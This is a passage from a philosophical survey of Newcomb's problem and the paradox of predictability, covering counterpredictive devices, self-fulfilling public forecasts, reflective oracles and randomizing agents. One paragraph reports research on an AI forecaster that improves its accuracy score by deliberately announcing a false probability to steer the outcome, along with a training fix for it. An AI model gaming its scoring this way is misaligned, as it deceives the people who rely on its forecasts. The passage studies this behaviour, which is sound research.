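Scriven's avoider has to work out the forecast, but much of the recent discussion is about a version in which the predictor must reveal it. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael 2019) describes a box that anyone could build, with a red light and a green light. Someone feeds it a forecast of which light it will flash, and it flashes the other.

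In a deterministic universe, the laws of nature and the universe's complete state at one time fix everything that happens later. In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knows both and can calculate the whole future. It ought to be able to forecast which light the box will flash. But if it has to feed its forecast into the box, the forecast will be wrong. Calculating faster doesn't help, because the box acts only after it receives the forecast.

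Philosophers call this the paradox of predictability. They agree that the intelligence cannot give a correct forecast to a device that works as designed, but they disagree about why, given that the intelligence seems to know everything it needs.

In 2010 Stefan Rummens and Stefaan Cuypers distinguished a predictor outside the universe from one inside it. An outside predictor can forecast the device correctly even if an inside predictor cannot. For example, it can foresee that the inside predictor will say "red" and that the device will flash green. The outside predictor's forecast isn't an event in the universe, so the device can't respond to it as it does to the inside predictor's forecast, which is a physical event that helps cause the flash. Dorst finds this distinction helpful but incomplete, because it doesn't explain what stops a predictor inside the universe from knowing enough.

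Ismael argues that this is because no such predictor can know the complete state of the universe. In Newtonian physics, no list of facts about the past settles what happens next, because something not on the list might also exert a force. The predictor would have to know that the list is complete, which it cannot learn by adding more facts. In special relativity, nothing travels faster than light, so some events that can affect the device at noon are too far away for a signal from them to have reached the predictor a minute earlier.

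Dorst objects that the predictor doesn't need to know that its list is complete, since it could guess this and be right. Its calculation should then give the correct answer, yet the device would still make the forecast false. He also describes a small universe made of a grid of cells with clearly marked edges. It seems that someone living there could explore the whole grid and work out its complete state at some past moment.

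Dorst defends a different solution, based on the laws of nature, which Ismael proposed in 2016 and later abandoned. According to Humeanism, laws summarize everything that ever happens and don't make anything happen. The device's response to the forecast is part of what they summarize, so a predictor cannot have the correct summary, use it properly, and arrive at a false forecast. Dorst compares the alternative, laws that already exist and fix the future, to a stone tablet on which God has written all of history in plain English. A person who reads on the tablet which light will flash, and then feeds this into the device, must somehow have misread "red" for "green", however often they checked. Dorst finds this mysterious. But the Humean solution requires the large assumption that the future does not yet exist, and he admits that it is unclear whether this is consistent with relativity.

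Syrakos (2024), in *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability*, denies that the paradox has any bearing on determinism. His example is a row of dominoes in which each one knocks over the next. A heavy block props up the last domino if it is in the nearer of two slots, and lets the domino fall if it is in the farther one. Anyone who can see the block can predict whether the last domino will fall. But if people must give their prediction by placing the block in the nearer slot for "fall" or the farther slot for "stand", every prediction will be wrong.

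Syrakos then restates the task without mentioning prediction. Either the block must go in the slot where it props up the domino and the domino must fall, or the block must go in the slot where it doesn't and the domino must stand. Nobody would be surprised that this is impossible or blame determinism for it. The dominoes are completely predictable, and the impossibility comes from the instructions. Syrakos thinks that a physical system also cannot predict its own complete future, even when nothing is set up to defeat the prediction, because that task is too complex.

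According to Dorst, Victor Gijsbers argued in 2021 that the similarity between Turing's proof and the paradox helps to solve the paradox. Syrakos replies that the comparison does not help to explain it. Gijsbers seems right about Scriven's version, in which the avoider has to repeat the predictor's calculation, as D does, and limits on computation matter. Syrakos seems right about Ismael's version, because her device only needs a switch that connects each input to the wrong light.

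Syrakos's explanation is enough for Newcomb's problem. Whatever laws of nature are, the device defeats the predictor only because it receives the forecast. Ismael herself notes that a forecast interferes with what the device does only if it is revealed, and Aaronson pointed out that such arguments do not rule out one agent secretly predicting another. Newcomb's predictor puts its forecast in a closed box, so an agent who wants to defeat it has to work the forecast out, which again raises Lewis and Richardson's question about who has time to finish calculating.

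### Objections to the problem itself

Several philosophers, like some of Gardner's correspondents, have argued that Newcomb's problem is defective. J. L. Mackie, whom Neal quotes, wrote in 1977 that no conceivable situation meets all the conditions that people naturally take the problem to have. He had a highly accurate predictor in mind. Mackie thought it pointless to ask what an agent should do if the agent's earlier character already determines the choice. He softened this view for cases where the predictor is imperfect because character does not rigidly determine the choice.

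Mackie's objection is weak even against a perfect predictor. An accountant's training may determine what total she will write under a column of figures, but she still has to add them up, and it makes sense to ask what the right total is. Similarly, an agent's character may determine the choice by determining which arguments the agent finds convincing. Neal requires only that agents be free in the ordinary sense, so that they can reconsider in front of the boxes and may change their minds.

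Another objection applies only to perfect predictors. Wolpert and Benford (2010) report in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* that some philosophers think a perfect predictor would amount to a time machine, because a future choice would determine a past forecast. Wolpert and Benford reply that Nozick asked only for high accuracy. The objection seems to fail even for perfect predictors, because a predictor that runs an exact duplicate of a program is always right about it without anything travelling back in time.

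Other critics, who do not rely on the predictor being perfect, hold that it is a mistake to look for the right choice because the problem is ill-formed or incoherent. Slezak calls this the "no box" view in *Demons, Deceivers And Liars* (2006). He counts Roy Sorensen, Graham Priest and himself among its supporters, and notes that Richard Jeffrey had recently given up his own earlier position.

Slezak's title compares Newcomb's problem to the Liar paradox, which concerns the sentence "This sentence is false". Gaifman's *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice* (1999) also starts from a comparison with the logic of truth. He proposes a principle that blocks rational agents from reasoning paradoxically about themselves, and applies it to Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma.

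The comparison with the Liar fits the counterpredictive agent better than it fits the standard problem. If the Liar sentence is true then it is false, and if it is false then it is true, so neither answer is consistent. Likewise, no forecast is correct for a counterpredictive agent who learns it. In the standard problem, either forecast can be correct. The predictor can forecast one-boxing and the agent can take one box, or the predictor can forecast two-boxing and the agent can take both. The standard problem is therefore more like "This sentence is true", which is consistent either way, though it may be hard to say what the agent should do.

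### The hidden regress

Maitzen and Wilson (2003), in *Newcomb's Hidden Regress*, make a more radical claim. They think that nobody can even understand Newcomb's problem, whatever the predictor's reliability and method, and however much money is in the boxes. They argue as follows:

1. An agent who has no idea that the contents of the opaque box depend on a forecast should obviously take both boxes. To face Newcomb's problem, the agent must believe that the predictor has forecast how many boxes it will take.
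2. This raises the question of how many boxes it will take *in which circumstances*. They can't be circumstances in which the agent has no belief about a forecast. A rational agent would obviously take both boxes there, so the agent could infer that the predictor forecast "two" and left the opaque box empty.
3. They must therefore be circumstances in which the agent believes that the predictor has forecast how many boxes it will take. But this description again ends with "how many boxes it will take", which raises the same question.

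A full description of the problem would therefore be infinitely long, and nobody could understand it. Maitzen and Wilson think the Prisoner's Dilemma has the same defect when the players meet only once.

One could try to avoid the regress by leaving out the predictor and having the agent simply accept that the million is probably there if it takes one box and probably not there if it takes both. Maitzen and Wilson answer that the probability of the million given one-boxing is undefined if the agent is certain not to one-box. They think a rational agent will be certain of this unless it already accepts the probabilities. But it can accept them only if it gives one-boxing some chance, so it can never come to accept them.

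The regress seems avoidable, because one can identify a choice without describing what the person believes. The short description "how many boxes the person in this room will take at noon" picks out one event. To forecast that event well, the predictor may have to consider what the person thinks about the forecast, but the person can understand what the forecast is about without spelling all this out. A place and a time give the phrase "those circumstances" content, although Maitzen and Wilson reject it as an answer because they think it has none until someone completes the description.

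Programs give another reason to doubt the argument. FairBot's choice against a copy of itself depends on the copy's choice against FairBot, yet FairBot's code is finite and anyone can read it. The circle about probabilities isn't vicious either, because while an agent is still undecided and gives both choices some chance, it can learn from other people's results how often one-boxers find the million.

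### Two games in one

Wolpert and Benford argue that Newcomb's problem mixes up two different games. They name a player for each. Fearful takes one box, because the forecast will probably match the choice. Realist takes both, because the predictor has already made its forecast. The players disagree about what the predictor controls and what the agent controls:

| | The predictor sets | The agent sets |
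|---|---|---|
| Fearful's game | How likely each forecast is, given the agent's choice | How likely the agent is to make each choice |
| Realist's game | How likely each forecast is | How likely the agent is to make each choice, which must be the same whatever the forecast |

In Fearful's game, the agent does best by taking one box if the predictor is accurate enough. In Realist's game, the agent does best by taking both. Wolpert and Benford prove that nobody can play both games at once. Suppose the predictor is right 90 percent of the time for each choice, and the agent takes one box half the time. For 100 such choices:

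| | Forecast was one-boxing | Forecast was two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent one-boxes | 45 | 5 |
| Agent two-boxes | 5 | 45 |

The agent takes one box in 45 cases out of 50 when the forecast is one-boxing and in 5 out of 50 when it is two-boxing. Realist's game requires these rates to be equal. With any accuracy above one half, they can be equal only if the agent is certain to make one of the choices. The argument therefore does not depend on perfect reliability, and Wolpert and Benford call stipulating perfect prediction "a red herring". Another version of the paper, *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?* (2018), adds that the payoffs don't matter either. It also mentions a theorem that every prediction algorithm must fail at some task, but says the theorem doesn't resolve the paradox.

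Neal replies that Newcomb's problem requires a predictor with some skill, and Realist's game leaves this out. If each choice is just as likely whatever the forecast, the predictor has no more skill than one that always predicts "two", and EDT and CDT no longer conflict.

Neal adds that people who take both boxes don't have to believe they are playing Realist's game. They can accept the numbers in the table above and only have to deny that the choice *causes* the forecast. Two things can be correlated without either causing the other, as the choice and the forecast are when the predictor sorts people into categories.

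This seems a good reply. Wolpert and Benford avoid causation because they consider it controversial, so they cannot state the view that most defenders of two-boxing hold. Their approach also leads them to say that nothing changes if the algorithm makes its "prediction" after the agent has chosen. But if the predictor filled the box after learning the choice, taking one box would cause the million to be there, and CDT would recommend taking one box instead of two.

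Their proof does rule out some agents, though. An agent, such as one that tosses a coin, might believe that it can make its choice as likely or unlikely as it wants, regardless of anything the predictor may have found out. If it is right, no predictor can do better than chance with it, so it cannot consistently believe that the forecast is probably correct. To trust the forecast, an agent has to accept that its choice will depend partly on things the predictor could have observed beforehand.

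## Whether the agent can learn the forecast before choosing

In the standard problem, the opaque box hides the forecast. Suppose instead that both boxes are transparent and everything else stays the same. The agent sees a million dollars if the predictor forecast one-boxing, and an empty box if it forecast two-boxing. The agent can therefore learn the forecast by looking, whereas Scriven's avoider had to repeat the predictor's calculation.

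Since the choice is no longer evidence about what is in the box, EDT and CDT both recommend taking the extra $1,000. A predictor can easily foresee this, so it leaves the box empty for followers of either theory, and they get $1,000.

### Four policies

An agent that never chooses at random has the same four policies here as one that can compute the forecast:

| Policy | If the box is full | If the box is empty | Forecasts that would be correct | Payoff if the forecast is correct |
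|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always take one box | Takes one | Takes one | "One" | $1,000,000 |
| Always take both boxes | Takes both | Takes both | "Two" | $1,000 |
| Do as forecast | Takes one | Takes both | "One" and "two" | $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
| Do the opposite | Takes both | Takes one | None | (never happens) |

The number of correct forecasts is therefore one, one, two and none. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that an accurate predictor cannot show its forecast to an agent who always does the opposite of what was forecast.

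A predictor who must show its forecast and must be right can therefore play only with agents who have one of the other three policies. If 50 people out of 1,000 always do the opposite of the forecast, a predictor who knows everyone's policy can turn those 50 away and be right about everyone else. If it has to play with everyone, it can be right about at most 95 percent of them. With an opaque box it wouldn't need to turn anyone away, because the 50 couldn't see the forecast and so couldn't act on it.

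If the agent does whatever is forecast, the predictor can choose either forecast and keep a perfect record. Its choice determines what the agent does and makes a $999,000 difference to the agent's payoff.

Demski and Garrabrant add that the agent itself chooses how it will respond to each forecast. If it always takes one box, the only correct forecast is that it will take one box, and the predictor then puts a million dollars in that box. But the agent must be willing to take the box and get nothing even when it sees that the box is empty, which will sometimes happen if the predictor makes mistakes. If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time about each kind of agent, those who always take one box average $990,000 and those who always take both average $11,000.

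People can also know how a game will end, respond in their own interest, and still make the forecast come true. *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy, 2015) describes a game in which Peter moves first. If he refuses to trade, both players get 0. If he trades with Mary, she can cooperate, and each gets 1, or she can cheat, and she gets 2 while he loses 1. In the usual analysis, Mary would cheat, so Peter refuses.

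If someone announced that Peter will trust Mary and that she will cheat him, Peter would refuse to trust her and the forecast would be wrong. Fourny and colleagues assume that Mary takes this into account. She reasons that Peter would have foreseen any cheating, so she cooperates, and he trusts her. Both players can know in advance that he will trust her and she will cooperate, and still act that way. But this forecast comes true only if Mary reasons like a one-boxer. Once Peter has trusted her, she would gain by cheating, and she would cheat if she followed CDT.

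### Public forecasts that come true

Social scientists have a similar problem with forecasts about large groups. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described self-fulfilling prophecies, and others began to ask whether a published forecast of people's behavior could be correct if those people might read it. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani concluded in *The Predictability of Social Events* that it could for market prices, and Herbert Simon reached the same conclusion for election polls.

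Their theorem gives conditions under which a self-consistent forecast exists. Let f(p) be the share of people who act a certain way after a forecaster announces that a share p will do so. The forecast is self-consistent if f(p) = p. Such a p exists whenever f is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the response jump.

The proof is short when there is only one share to forecast. A share can't be below 0 or above 1, so f(p) − p is at least 0 when p = 0 and at most 0 when p = 1. If f has no jumps, the difference must equal 0 for some p from 0 to 1. The proof for several quantities at once uses a more general result, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

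Suppose 80 percent of a town's drivers would take the coast road if they expected it to be empty, but forecasts of heavy traffic put some of them off. The share who take the road is 0.8 − 0.5p when the forecaster announces p. If the forecaster announces 0.8, only 40 percent take it. If the forecaster announces 0.4 the next day, 60 percent do. The forecast that comes true satisfies

p = 0.8 − 0.5p, so p = 0.8 / 1.5 ≈ 0.533.

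To find this number, the forecaster has to know how people would respond to each possible forecast, as well as what they would do if they heard none. This includes knowing how far they believe the forecast, as Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*. If the drivers are sceptical and respond only half as strongly, the share on the road is 0.8 − 0.25p and the correct forecast is 0.64. A forecaster who thought they were fully convinced would announce 0.533, but 67 percent of them would be on the road.

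Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulties of forecasting in public are the same as those of forecasting in private, where nobody hears the forecast. Palacio-Vera thinks they expect too much of forecasters, who may never find the correct forecast even if it exists. In his model, people revise their expectations after each mistake. He divides them into "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, and "trackers", who do the same as others. If there are enough hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how far people believe the public forecast.

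When everyone is a tracker, as in a bank run, a forecast that people fully believe can come true even if no correct private forecast was possible. Depositors who hear that there will be a run withdraw their money, and those who hear that there won't be one leave it in the bank. Like the agent who does as forecast, they make either forecast come true, so a forecaster they trust can decide whether there is a run.

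The existence result also has limits. Jordan (1980) found in *On the predictability of economic events* that even an otherwise well-behaved economy with uncertainty may have no statistically correct public forecast unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986) nevertheless maintained in *Predictability and Reflexivity* that at least one correct forecast exists in most cases where public forecasts tend to defeat themselves.

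### One person's yes-or-no choice

The theorem doesn't apply to a single person who must take either one box or both, because no option lies between them. The counterpredictive agent's choice jumps from one to the other without passing through a point where it agrees with the forecast.

A crowd of contrary people can be easier to forecast than one of its members. Suppose a forecaster announces the share of drivers, p, who will take the coast road, and each driver takes it only if p is below a personal limit. If the limits are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share who take the road is 1 − p, so a forecast of one half comes true. Each driver switches abruptly, but they switch at different values of p, so the response of a large crowd is nearly smooth. If every driver had the same limit of one half, no forecast would be right, because everyone would take the road if the forecast were below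 one half and no one would otherwise.

The predictor can try to smooth out one person's response by forecasting a probability. Suppose it announces a probability q that the agent will take one box, and a contrary agent responds by taking one box with probability 1 − q. A forecast of q = 0.5 then matches the agent's actual probability. But this works only if the agent is willing to randomize. If the agent instead takes both boxes whenever q is at least 0.5, and one box otherwise, the probability of taking one box jumps from 1 to 0 at q = 0.5, so every q is wrong.

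Even a self-consistent probability may be of little use for filling the box, because the predictor has to put in either a million dollars or nothing. If it announces 0.5 and the agent then tosses a fair coin, the predictor is right half the time whatever it puts in the box. That is below the reliability of 0.5005 at which EDT starts to favour one-boxing.

A predictor may also have an incentive to avoid the self-consistent forecast. Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, consider an AI system that is scored on the accuracy of its stated probabilities but can influence the outcome by stating them. The scoring rule rewards honesty in forecasters who have no such influence. Suppose an event happens with probability 0.1 + 0.6p after the system announces p. The self-consistent forecast is 0.25, and its average squared error is 0.1875. If the system announces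 0 instead, the event happens 10 percent of the time and the error falls to 0.1. The system gets a better score by deliberately announcing a false probability, because this makes the outcome easier to predict.

The "stop-gradient" in the title changes the training method so that it adjusts each forecast as though the forecast had no effect on the outcome. In this example, training this way would gradually move the forecast to 0.25.

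### Reflective oracles

Randomness can also make forecasts self-consistent when programs predict each other. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can answer. Programs may consult an oracle, but the usual kind answers questions only about programs that don't consult it. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, defined an oracle that can answer questions about programs that do consult it.

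Each question names a program and a number p, and asks whether the program outputs 1 with probability greater than p. For programs that always halt with a 0 or a 1, the rules are:

1. If the probability is greater than p, the oracle answers yes.
2. If the probability is less than p, it answers no.
3. If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random.

Suppose a program queries an oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 0.5, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. An oracle that always answered yes would be wrong, because the program would always output 0. Always answering no would also be wrong, because the program would always output 1. If the oracle answers yes with probability a, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − a. The rules allow this only if a = 0.5, so the program outputs 1 exactly half the time. Fallenstein and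 her co-authors proved that some oracle follows the rules for all programs at once.

But the oracle doesn't make a counterpredictive agent any easier to predict. The answers to different calls are independent, even when the question is the same. Suppose the predictor asks the oracle about this agent and fills the box accordingly, while the agent asks the same question and does the opposite of the answer it gets. They get separate random answers, so the predictor is right only half the time.

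Reflective oracles are more useful for agents who have to learn about each other. To learn how another agent behaves, an agent must start by giving some probability to the other's actual strategy. But each agent's strategy depends on its beliefs about the other. Finding a consistent set of starting beliefs is called the grain of truth problem.

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) solved this problem in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* with the class of all environments that a program can produce using a reflective oracle. The best strategies for these environments belong to the same class, so players can give some probability to each other's strategies. If the players explore in a suitable way, they also get arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player would gain by changing strategy alone.

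Two papers from 2025 extend this work. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* includes an agent that predicts itself and has consistent beliefs about its own policy. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* applies reflective oracles, and a new variant called a reflective universal inductor, to agents that learn in a world containing other learning agents.

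Leike and colleagues call their solution purely theoretical. Some reflective oracles are limit computable, which means a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, though there may be no way to tell when it has settled. This doesn't help a predictor who has to fill the box by a deadline. Demski and Garrabrant also note that agents of this kind need unlimited processing power and know every consequence of their beliefs.

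### Inferring the forecast from what one knows about oneself

An agent facing an opaque box may still be able to work out the forecast from what it knows about itself. Weber (2016), in *A robust resolution of Newcomb's paradox*, treats the problem as a game in which the agent thinks the predictor might see its choice and then change the box's contents. With the usual prizes, the agent does best to take one box if it thinks the chance of this is at least one in a thousand, and both boxes otherwise. The predictor knows what chance the agent assigns, so it can work out the choice and is always right.

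The agent can do the predictor's calculation and work out what is in the box. This doesn't make the forecast wrong, because the agent's best choice is the same whether the box is full or empty. An agent who knows that the million is there leaves the $1,000 behind for fear that the predictor will take the million back. In Newcomb's problem, however, nobody can change what is in the box, so the probability that the predictor will take the million back is 0, and Weber's agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

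Most people have a less exact source of evidence in their first inclination, which the tickle defence relies on. Suppose half of all agents are first inclined to take one box and half to take both, and nine out of ten act on their first inclination. A predictor who measures the inclination and forecasts accordingly has R = 0.9. But an agent who knows how the predictor works and notices its own first inclination to take one box can be certain that the million is there.

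Neal excludes such cases by requiring that nothing the agent knows should change its trust in the forecast. This requirement is reasonable for a predictor who either looks at something the agent cannot feel, such as a gene with a weak and indirect influence, or simulates the agent's deliberation to the end. It isn't reasonable for a predictor who stops at the agent's first inclination.

The philosopher Ellery Eells thought that rational agents always have enough evidence of this kind. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger 2023) explains that Eells assumed that whatever lets the predictor forecast a rational agent's choice must affect that choice through the agent's beliefs and desires. If the agent knows its own beliefs and desires, its choice therefore gives it no further evidence about the forecast, and EDT recommends taking both boxes.

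Brian Skyrms showed that deliberation need not lead there. In his model, the agent has a probability x of taking both boxes and keeps adjusting it towards whichever choice currently has the higher value under EDT. As the agent becomes surer of what it will do, it learns more about its own beliefs and desires, and its choice becomes weaker evidence about what is in the box. One-boxing has the higher value as long as the probability of the million is more than 0.1 percentage points higher given one-boxing than given two-boxing.

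Suppose, for example, that the gap is 80 percentage points when the agent is evenly undecided, and shrinks in proportion to x(1 − x), where x is the agent's probability of taking both boxes. An undecided agent moves towards one-boxing until x is about 0.0003. It stops there, almost certain to take one box, because the two choices have equal value. It would move towards two-boxing only if it started more than 99.97 percent sure of taking both.

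Huttegger changes one of Skyrms's assumptions and finds more cases in which EDT and CDT agree after deliberation. The two theories still conflict when agents expect to carry out their choices imperfectly.

### Whether a deliberating agent can predict its own act

Skyrms's model gives the agent a probability for its own choice while it is still deciding. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that this makes no sense, and Isaac Levi later called Spohn's claim "deliberation crowds out prediction". *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi 2007) defends the claim with an argument about betting.

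Suppose an agent prefers taking one box, and someone offers it a bet that pays $100 if it takes one box. The agent can make sure of winning, so it should be willing to pay any price below $100. If the price people will pay for a bet measures how strongly they believe they will win, the agent must already be certain that it will take one box. Two-boxing is then no longer a real possibility for it, and it has nothing left to decide. To avoid this result, Levi says that deliberating agents should not assign probabilities to their options. He thinks these probabilities would be useless for deciding, though not incoherent.

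Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?*, replies that offering the bet can change what the agent is likely to do, so the price doesn't measure what the agent believed before the offer. This is a good reply to the betting argument, because the agent could still have had a probability before the offer, even if the bet can't measure it. Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation welcomes prediction*, also rejects the main arguments for the thesis and suggests several uses for probabilities of one's own acts.

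Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, think much of this dispute is about words. They imagine an agent who carries a digital assistant that tracks how likely the agent is to do various things. The agent has probabilities for its acts while it deliberates if the assistant's probabilities count as its own, but not if having a probability requires a willingness to bet.

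James Joyce opposes Levi's thesis, but he also holds that a deliberating agent may ignore any evidence about what it is likely to do. Liu and Price regard this as nearly the same thesis. In *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, Joyce (2007) argues that agents' beliefs about their immediate acts are closely tied to the causes of those acts, so by making up their minds, agents can create evidence that outweighs earlier correlations. Someone who has taken both boxes in every practice round can still firmly decide to take one, and that decision is better evidence of what they will do than the practice rounds were.

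*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers the claim that even a predictor with full information can't always predict a free agent who doesn't choose at random. In its example, a machine shows Bob its prediction and he does something else. But the prediction fails because Bob's policy is to do the opposite of what he is shown. An agent who always takes one box may be just as free, and the machine can show it a correct prediction.

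If agents can predict their own choices, they can also estimate what is in the box. Suppose R is 0.9 and the agent thinks it is 95 percent likely to take one box. The probability that the million is there is then

0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86.

If the agent changes its mind because the million is so likely to be there, and becomes 95 percent likely to take both boxes, the same calculation puts the probability of the million at only 0.14. Later decisions can't change the agent's first inclination, however. If the predictor used only that inclination, an agent who remembers it can take both boxes and stay just as sure of the million.

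## Whether an agent can make itself unpredictable

An agent that cannot learn the forecast can still try to make it wrong by tossing a coin. If the agent takes one box on heads and both on tails, a predictor who knows everything about the agent but not how the coin will land will be right only half the time. In an endnote to his 1969 paper, Nozick specified that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if the agent chooses at random. The predictor then only has to foresee that the agent will toss a coin. The agent finds nothing in the opaque box, so it gets $0 on heads and $1,000 on tails, or $500 on average.

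Neal thinks the rule against choosing at random has no good motivation. People often choose at random, for example in games, and he finds forbidding it as odd as leaving the box empty for anyone whose reasoning involves logarithms.

It is also unclear whether "random" in Nozick's rule means random for the agent or for the predictor. Neal describes an agent who decides to take one box if the digits of its phone number add up to an even number. The agent probably doesn't know the total until it works it out, so the choice is random from its point of view. But a predictor who foresees the method and has a phone book can forecast the choice perfectly.

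### Agents who choose with a fixed probability

Neal uses an example to show what goes wrong without the rule. Half of all agents take one box with probability 0.8, and the other half do so with probability 0.2. The predictor can tell the two groups apart but cannot foresee how any individual's randomizing will turn out. It forecasts one-boxing for the first group and two-boxing for the second. For 1,000 agents:

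| | Forecast | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group (0.8) | One box | 400 | 100 |
| Second group (0.2) | Two boxes | 100 | 400 |

The predictor is right about 400 of the 500 one-boxers and 400 of the 500 two-boxers, so R is 0.8 for both choices. But an agent who has settled on a 0.8 probability of one-boxing can deduce that the forecast was one-boxing. The forecast is then certain to be correct if the agent takes one box and wrong if it takes both. The million is there either way, so EDT and CDT both recommend ignoring the random device and taking both boxes.

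Neal considers weakening his condition on what the agent may know. The agent would only need to think, before the random device gives its result, that the forecast is correct with probability R. Agents in both groups meet this condition. But it doesn't restore the conflict between EDT and CDT over the final choice, because the device's result is no evidence about the forecast.

He also reports an alternative to Nozick's rule, which Aaronson proposed in 2013. If the predictor foresees that the agent will take one box with probability p, it puts the million in the box with the same probability. The agent's average winnings are then

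p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000,

which is highest when p = 1. An agent who follows EDT therefore always takes one box. An agent who follows CDT treats the contents of the box as fixed and sets p to 0, since taking the second box always adds $1,000. The two theories conflict as before, but now over which probability to choose.

This rule treats randomizers more fairly than Nozick's, since an agent who takes one box 99 percent of the time loses only about 1 percent of the million. But the box's contents then match the agent's choice less often. If the predictor fills the box with probability p and the agent independently takes one box with probability p, they match with probability p² + (1 − p)². This is 0.68 for p = 0.8 and only 0.5 for p = 0.5, which is no better than chance even if the predictor knows the agent's probability exactly.

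Aaronson distinguishes this kind of unpredictability from a stronger one. Nobody can say when a radioactive atom will decay, but physicists can give the probability of decay within an hour. He calls a system "free" only if no outside observer could reliably work out even the probabilities, using any measurements that leave the system intact. A person who tosses a coin is unpredictable only in the weaker sense. If people are free in his stronger sense, a predictor may be unable to find the p that his rule requires.

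### When randomizing pays

In the standard problem, an agent has little reason to randomize. Neal points out that the usual arguments favour taking either one box or both, and that an agent who finds the two choices equally good can simply pick either.

An agent can gain slightly if the predictor knows the probability of each choice but forecasts whichever is more likely. In Neal's example, members of the first group always find the million and take the extra $1,000 a fifth of the time, so they average $1,000,200. An agent who took one box with probability just above one half would average almost $1,000,500, and the predictor would be right about this agent only slightly more than half the time.

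Neal's own example of a gain involves a predictor that simulates the agent imperfectly. It runs three simulations and forecasts what the majority do. Suppose the agent and all three simulated agents independently take one box with probability p. The probability that at least two of the simulated agents take one box is

q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³,

and the agent's average winnings are q × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000. These are highest when p(1 − p) = 1/6,000, which gives a p of about 0.99983.

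| Probability of taking one box | Average winnings |
|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000,000.00 |
| 0.99983 | $1,000,000.08 |
| 0.999 | $999,998.00 |
| 0.9 | $972,100.00 |

Taking both boxes once in about 6,000 times is worth about 17 cents on average. The agent loses the million only if at least two simulated agents take both boxes, which is so rare that the average loss is only about 8 cents. With a single simulation the agent gains nothing, because one simulated agent who takes both boxes is enough to empty the box.

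The gain grows with the number of simulations, and by the same calculation it is about $3.87 with five. With very many simulations, the predictor in effect learns the agent's probability and forecasts the more likely choice, so the gain approaches $500.

The agent may also be one of the simulated agents. If it thinks it is equally likely to be any of the four, the chance that it is the original is one quarter, and in that case taking one box costs $1,000. If it is simulated, its choice matters only when the other two simulated agents disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). These considerations balance when

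¼ × $1,000 = ¾ × 2p(1 − p) × $1,000,000,

which again gives p(1 − p) = 1/6,000. Neal takes this to refute the idea that an agent and its simulations must be treated as a single person who necessarily makes the same choice. They share a policy here, but the policy is to randomize, and their results can differ. The example requires that the simulations don't reproduce the fall of the agent's own coin. A simulation that included the coin and the table accurately enough could forecast how it would land.

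### Problems in which the agent wants the forecast to be wrong

Randomizing matters much more when the agent gains by being mispredicted. In a story that Allan Gibbard and William Harper brought into decision theory in the 1970s, a man meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death will come for him the next day. Death follows an appointment book based on reliable forecasts of where people will be. The man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. The more confident he becomes that he will flee, the more likely it seems that Death will be in Aleppo, and the better staying looks. If he then leans towards staying, fleeing looks better. He gets no stable advice from CDT, because each option looks worse than the other once he has settled on it.

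Jack Spencer and Ian Wells describe a predictor called the Frustrater. The agent can take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. The Frustrater puts $100 in box B if it forecast box A, $100 in box A if it forecast box B, and $50 in each box if it forecast the envelope. The boxes always hold $100 between them, so whatever the agent believes about the forecast, at least one box has an expected value of at least $50. CDT therefore never recommends the envelope, but an agent who follows CDT and takes a box will usually find it empty. EDT recommends the envelope.

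Neal discusses a third problem, in which a seller offers two boxes for $1 each. The buyer may buy one box or neither, and the seller has put $3 in each box that it forecast the buyer would not buy. If the seller is right 90 percent of the time about people who buy, the box they buy contains 30 cents on average.

An agent who can toss a fair coin that the predictor cannot foresee does well in all three:

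| Problem | If the forecast is always correct | If the agent tosses a coin |
|---|---|---|
| Death in Damascus | The man dies | He survives half the time |
| The Frustrater | $0 from either box, $40 from the envelope | $50 on average |
| The seller | The buyer loses $1, or gets $0 by not buying | The buyer gains at least 50 cents on average |

These problems therefore remain difficult only if the agent cannot randomize effectively. Spencer and Wells suppose that it cannot, or that the Frustrater detects randomizing and punishes it severely. This is close to Nozick's rule, but here the rule removes the agent's best option, whereas in the standard problem the agent had almost nothing to gain by randomizing.

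Neal argues that forbidding agents to randomize may not be enough, because some may do it without meaning to. His example is Newcomb insurance, which Ahmed introduced in 2014. The opaque box holds $100 if the predictor forecast one-boxing and nothing if it forecast two-boxing, and the transparent box is empty. After choosing, but before the opaque box is opened, the agent must bet on whether the forecast was right. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. The total winnings are:

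| Plan | Forecast was one-boxing | Forecast was two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take one, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| Take one, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Take both, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Take both, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

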